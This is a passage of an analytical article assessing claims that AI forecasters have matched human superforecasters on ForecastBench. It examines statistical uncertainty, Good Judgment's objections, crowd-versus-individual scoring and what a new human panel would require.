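
Market questions make up half of the overall score, so their noise alone gives the overall comparison a margin of error of about 0.012. A superforecaster lead of 0.010 could easily go undetected.

The other three p-values imply that those systems scored about one standard error worse than the panel. That is weak evidence in favor of the superforecasters, so "likely parity" seems a generous description. It is a fairer description of Cassi's system, which scored nearly the same as the panel.

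A single question can change the ranking when scores are this close. Only 57 of the panel's market questions have resolved, and together they count as much as its 521 resolved dataset forecasts. Suppose the panel gave an event a 90% chance and the market gave it 80%. The panel's adjusted score on that question is −0.03 if the event happens and 0.17 if it doesn't. The difference between those two scores changes the panel's overall index by about 0.3 points, three times the gap in September.

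The institute acknowledges most of this. Its report says that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that the rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Its researchers have since been more cautious. In November, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) described AI forecasters as "approaching the best human forecasters".

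### Why data helps the machines

According to the institute, AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions.

Models are well suited to these questions. To forecast whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual, a program can download the whole data series, count how often similar increases happened before, and repeat the calculation for all eight dates. A panel member with 97 probabilities to submit had much less time for that. Good Judgment adds that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because weather models already do it. Beating the panel at such a task is weak evidence that AI has better judgment than skilled people.

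Developers also know the question templates and data sources, so they can build tools for them in advance. Good Judgment compares this to an open-book exam, whereas the panel took the test blind. That slightly overstates the advantage, since knowing a template does not reveal future events such as riots, but preparation could still matter a lot because the panel's lead was small. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026.

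Market questions are a better test of judgment, although some of them also depend heavily on data. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the parity report, gives the examples of whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. It calls these dataset questions "in market clothing" because sports databases and climate records can resolve them. But a question that is easy to resolve can be hard to forecast. Predicting who will score more goals requires thinking about injuries, opponents and playing time. The complaint is stronger for the temperature question, at least once much of July has passed.

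### Good Judgment's other objections

Good Judgment's main objection is that the institute compares improving AI systems with a fixed 2024 panel that answered different questions. The objection is correct, and adjusting for harder questions only partly resolves it, because the adjustment can't show how today's superforecasters would have answered them.

The company also says that the panel worked "largely alone" and not in teams, although research shows that teams forecast better. The company overlooks the second half of the experiment, when the panelists could share and discuss their forecasts. Still, a few days of optional discussion is very different from working in an established team. Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, has others challenge their reasoning, and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives.

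A larger group alone would probably add little, for the same reason that adding bots to a team soon stops helping. Teamwork could matter more. Updating improves forecasts, but a fair test would let the bots update too.

Another objection is that the leading systems may just be following the market price, as GPT-4.5 did. Good Judgment says the July report doesn't explore this. But the superforecasters saw the price too. According to Dominus, it came with all 90 market questions in the human set, and one panelist wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying the price also can't explain a score clearly better than the price's own, so Cassi's system and the panel may both have started from the price and improved on it.

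Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because cheap AI forecasts of equal quality would compete with what it sells. That is a reason to check its evidence, but most of its criticisms of the panel match caveats the institute itself published. The two organizations are also on friendly terms, and the institute's president is Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name.

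The company's evidence that its forecasters are still better is weaker. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. For example, they gave the September 2025 cut a 100% chance beforehand, when the market's probability was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled rate meetings a year, so the test covers few decisions, and moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.006.

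Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, counting Alaska, which was still undecided, as a Democratic win. About 0.012 of the 0.015 difference comes from Democratic wins in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the superforecasters had given the Democrat a better chance than the market had. One correct guess about the national mood could produce that result. The comparison included no AI system.

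### A crowd against a single forecaster

The panel's median forecast scores 68.9. Harford gives this as the score of the typical superforecaster, but the median forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's. A reader of the October 2025 results from Bastani and colleagues called it unfair to compare such a median with a single model, and suggested comparing individuals with individuals and crowds with crowds.

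The advantage of a crowd is easiest to calculate for the average forecast, which usually behaves much like the median. If fᵢ is one member's forecast, f̄ the group's average and o the outcome, then

average of (fᵢ − o)² = (f̄ − o)² + variance of the fᵢ.

For example, if two people give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09. This is lower than the average penalty by exactly the variance of the two forecasts, 0.1² = 0.01.

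By this formula, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points among the panelists' forecasts would explain the whole gap of 0.020 in October 2025. The average superforecaster would then have been no better than GPT-4.5. The true spread may have been smaller, because the panelists could see each other's answers. Researchers could calculate it from the individual forecasts, which the institute publishes.

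The objection is weaker for newer systems that combine several forecasts. Bastani and colleagues report that xAI's January entry averaged eight forecasts, the same as the average number of superforecasters per question, and that Cassi's system combined several models. However, eight runs of one model are less diverse than eight people.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to hire a team of superforecasters or pay for an AI system should compare the two as they would use them. Alexander points out that the team would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so an AI system could be the better choice even if it were slightly less accurate. Individual scores are more useful for finding out whether a model has better judgment than a skilled person. The two comparisons can give different results. In Wilson's summer results, the teams were nearly level, but four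 of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

### Many entries against one panel

The leaderboard can include any number of AI systems but has only one superforecaster panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in one of the institute's surveys who warned that, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

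If 20 systems are all worse than the panel by two standard errors of their own scores, each has a 2.3% chance of finishing ahead by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 37% if their luck is independent. The real figure would be lower because the systems answer many of the same questions and tend to be lucky together.

On the preliminary leaderboard, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April. The institute expects many of the 17 models that were ahead in July to stay ahead on dataset questions. That is plausible, because luck is less likely to explain so many leads, but some of the models will probably fall behind too.

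Luck may also have affected the panel's result. If the panel happened to do unusually well on its 57 resolved market questions, every later system looks worse than it should, and the reverse is true if it did unusually badly. Only more human forecasts, not more AI entries, can reduce this error.

### Pairs and conditional questions

Parity also applies only to the questions now in ForecastBench. Half of the original benchmark consisted of paired questions, on which the models did especially badly. No superforecasters answered the pairs, but Karger and colleagues estimated a human score by treating the two events as independent and multiplying the panel's separate forecasts. This crude estimate was 0.076, while the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130. The current format of 250 dataset and 250 market questions appears to leave out the pairs.

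Newer models may handle combinations better, but they still struggle with related questions. Lee and colleagues had 24 models forecast events in the strategy game *Freeciv*, then revealed one fact about the game's future and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged how far to move. None beat a simple base rate that ignored the fact. Most models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that superforecasters would do better.

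### What a new panel would need

A new panel would test people and current AI systems on the same questions again, which would remove the need to extrapolate for the systems tested in that round. The results would start to go out of date immediately. Good Judgment says a new panel would only restart that process, but removing the extrapolation would be a further benefit.

The institute would also have to decide whether the panelists may use AI. De Neufville says top forecasters already use it to find information and check their own analysis. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Superforecasters may gain less because they make fewer mistakes, though today's assistants are much better than the one tested. Ideally the institute would run one panel with AI, to see whether people still improve on what AI can do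 alone, and another without it, to see whether AI now has better judgment than unaided people.

A repeat of the 2024 panel would need many more market questions. An 80% chance of detecting a true score difference of 0.010 between the panel and the best AI system would take about 330 resolved questions, if that difference varies from question to question as much as the 2024 panel's lead over the market did. In two years, 57 of the original 90 market questions have resolved. At that rate, the institute would have to ask roughly 520, about twice as many as one round of ForecastBench contains.
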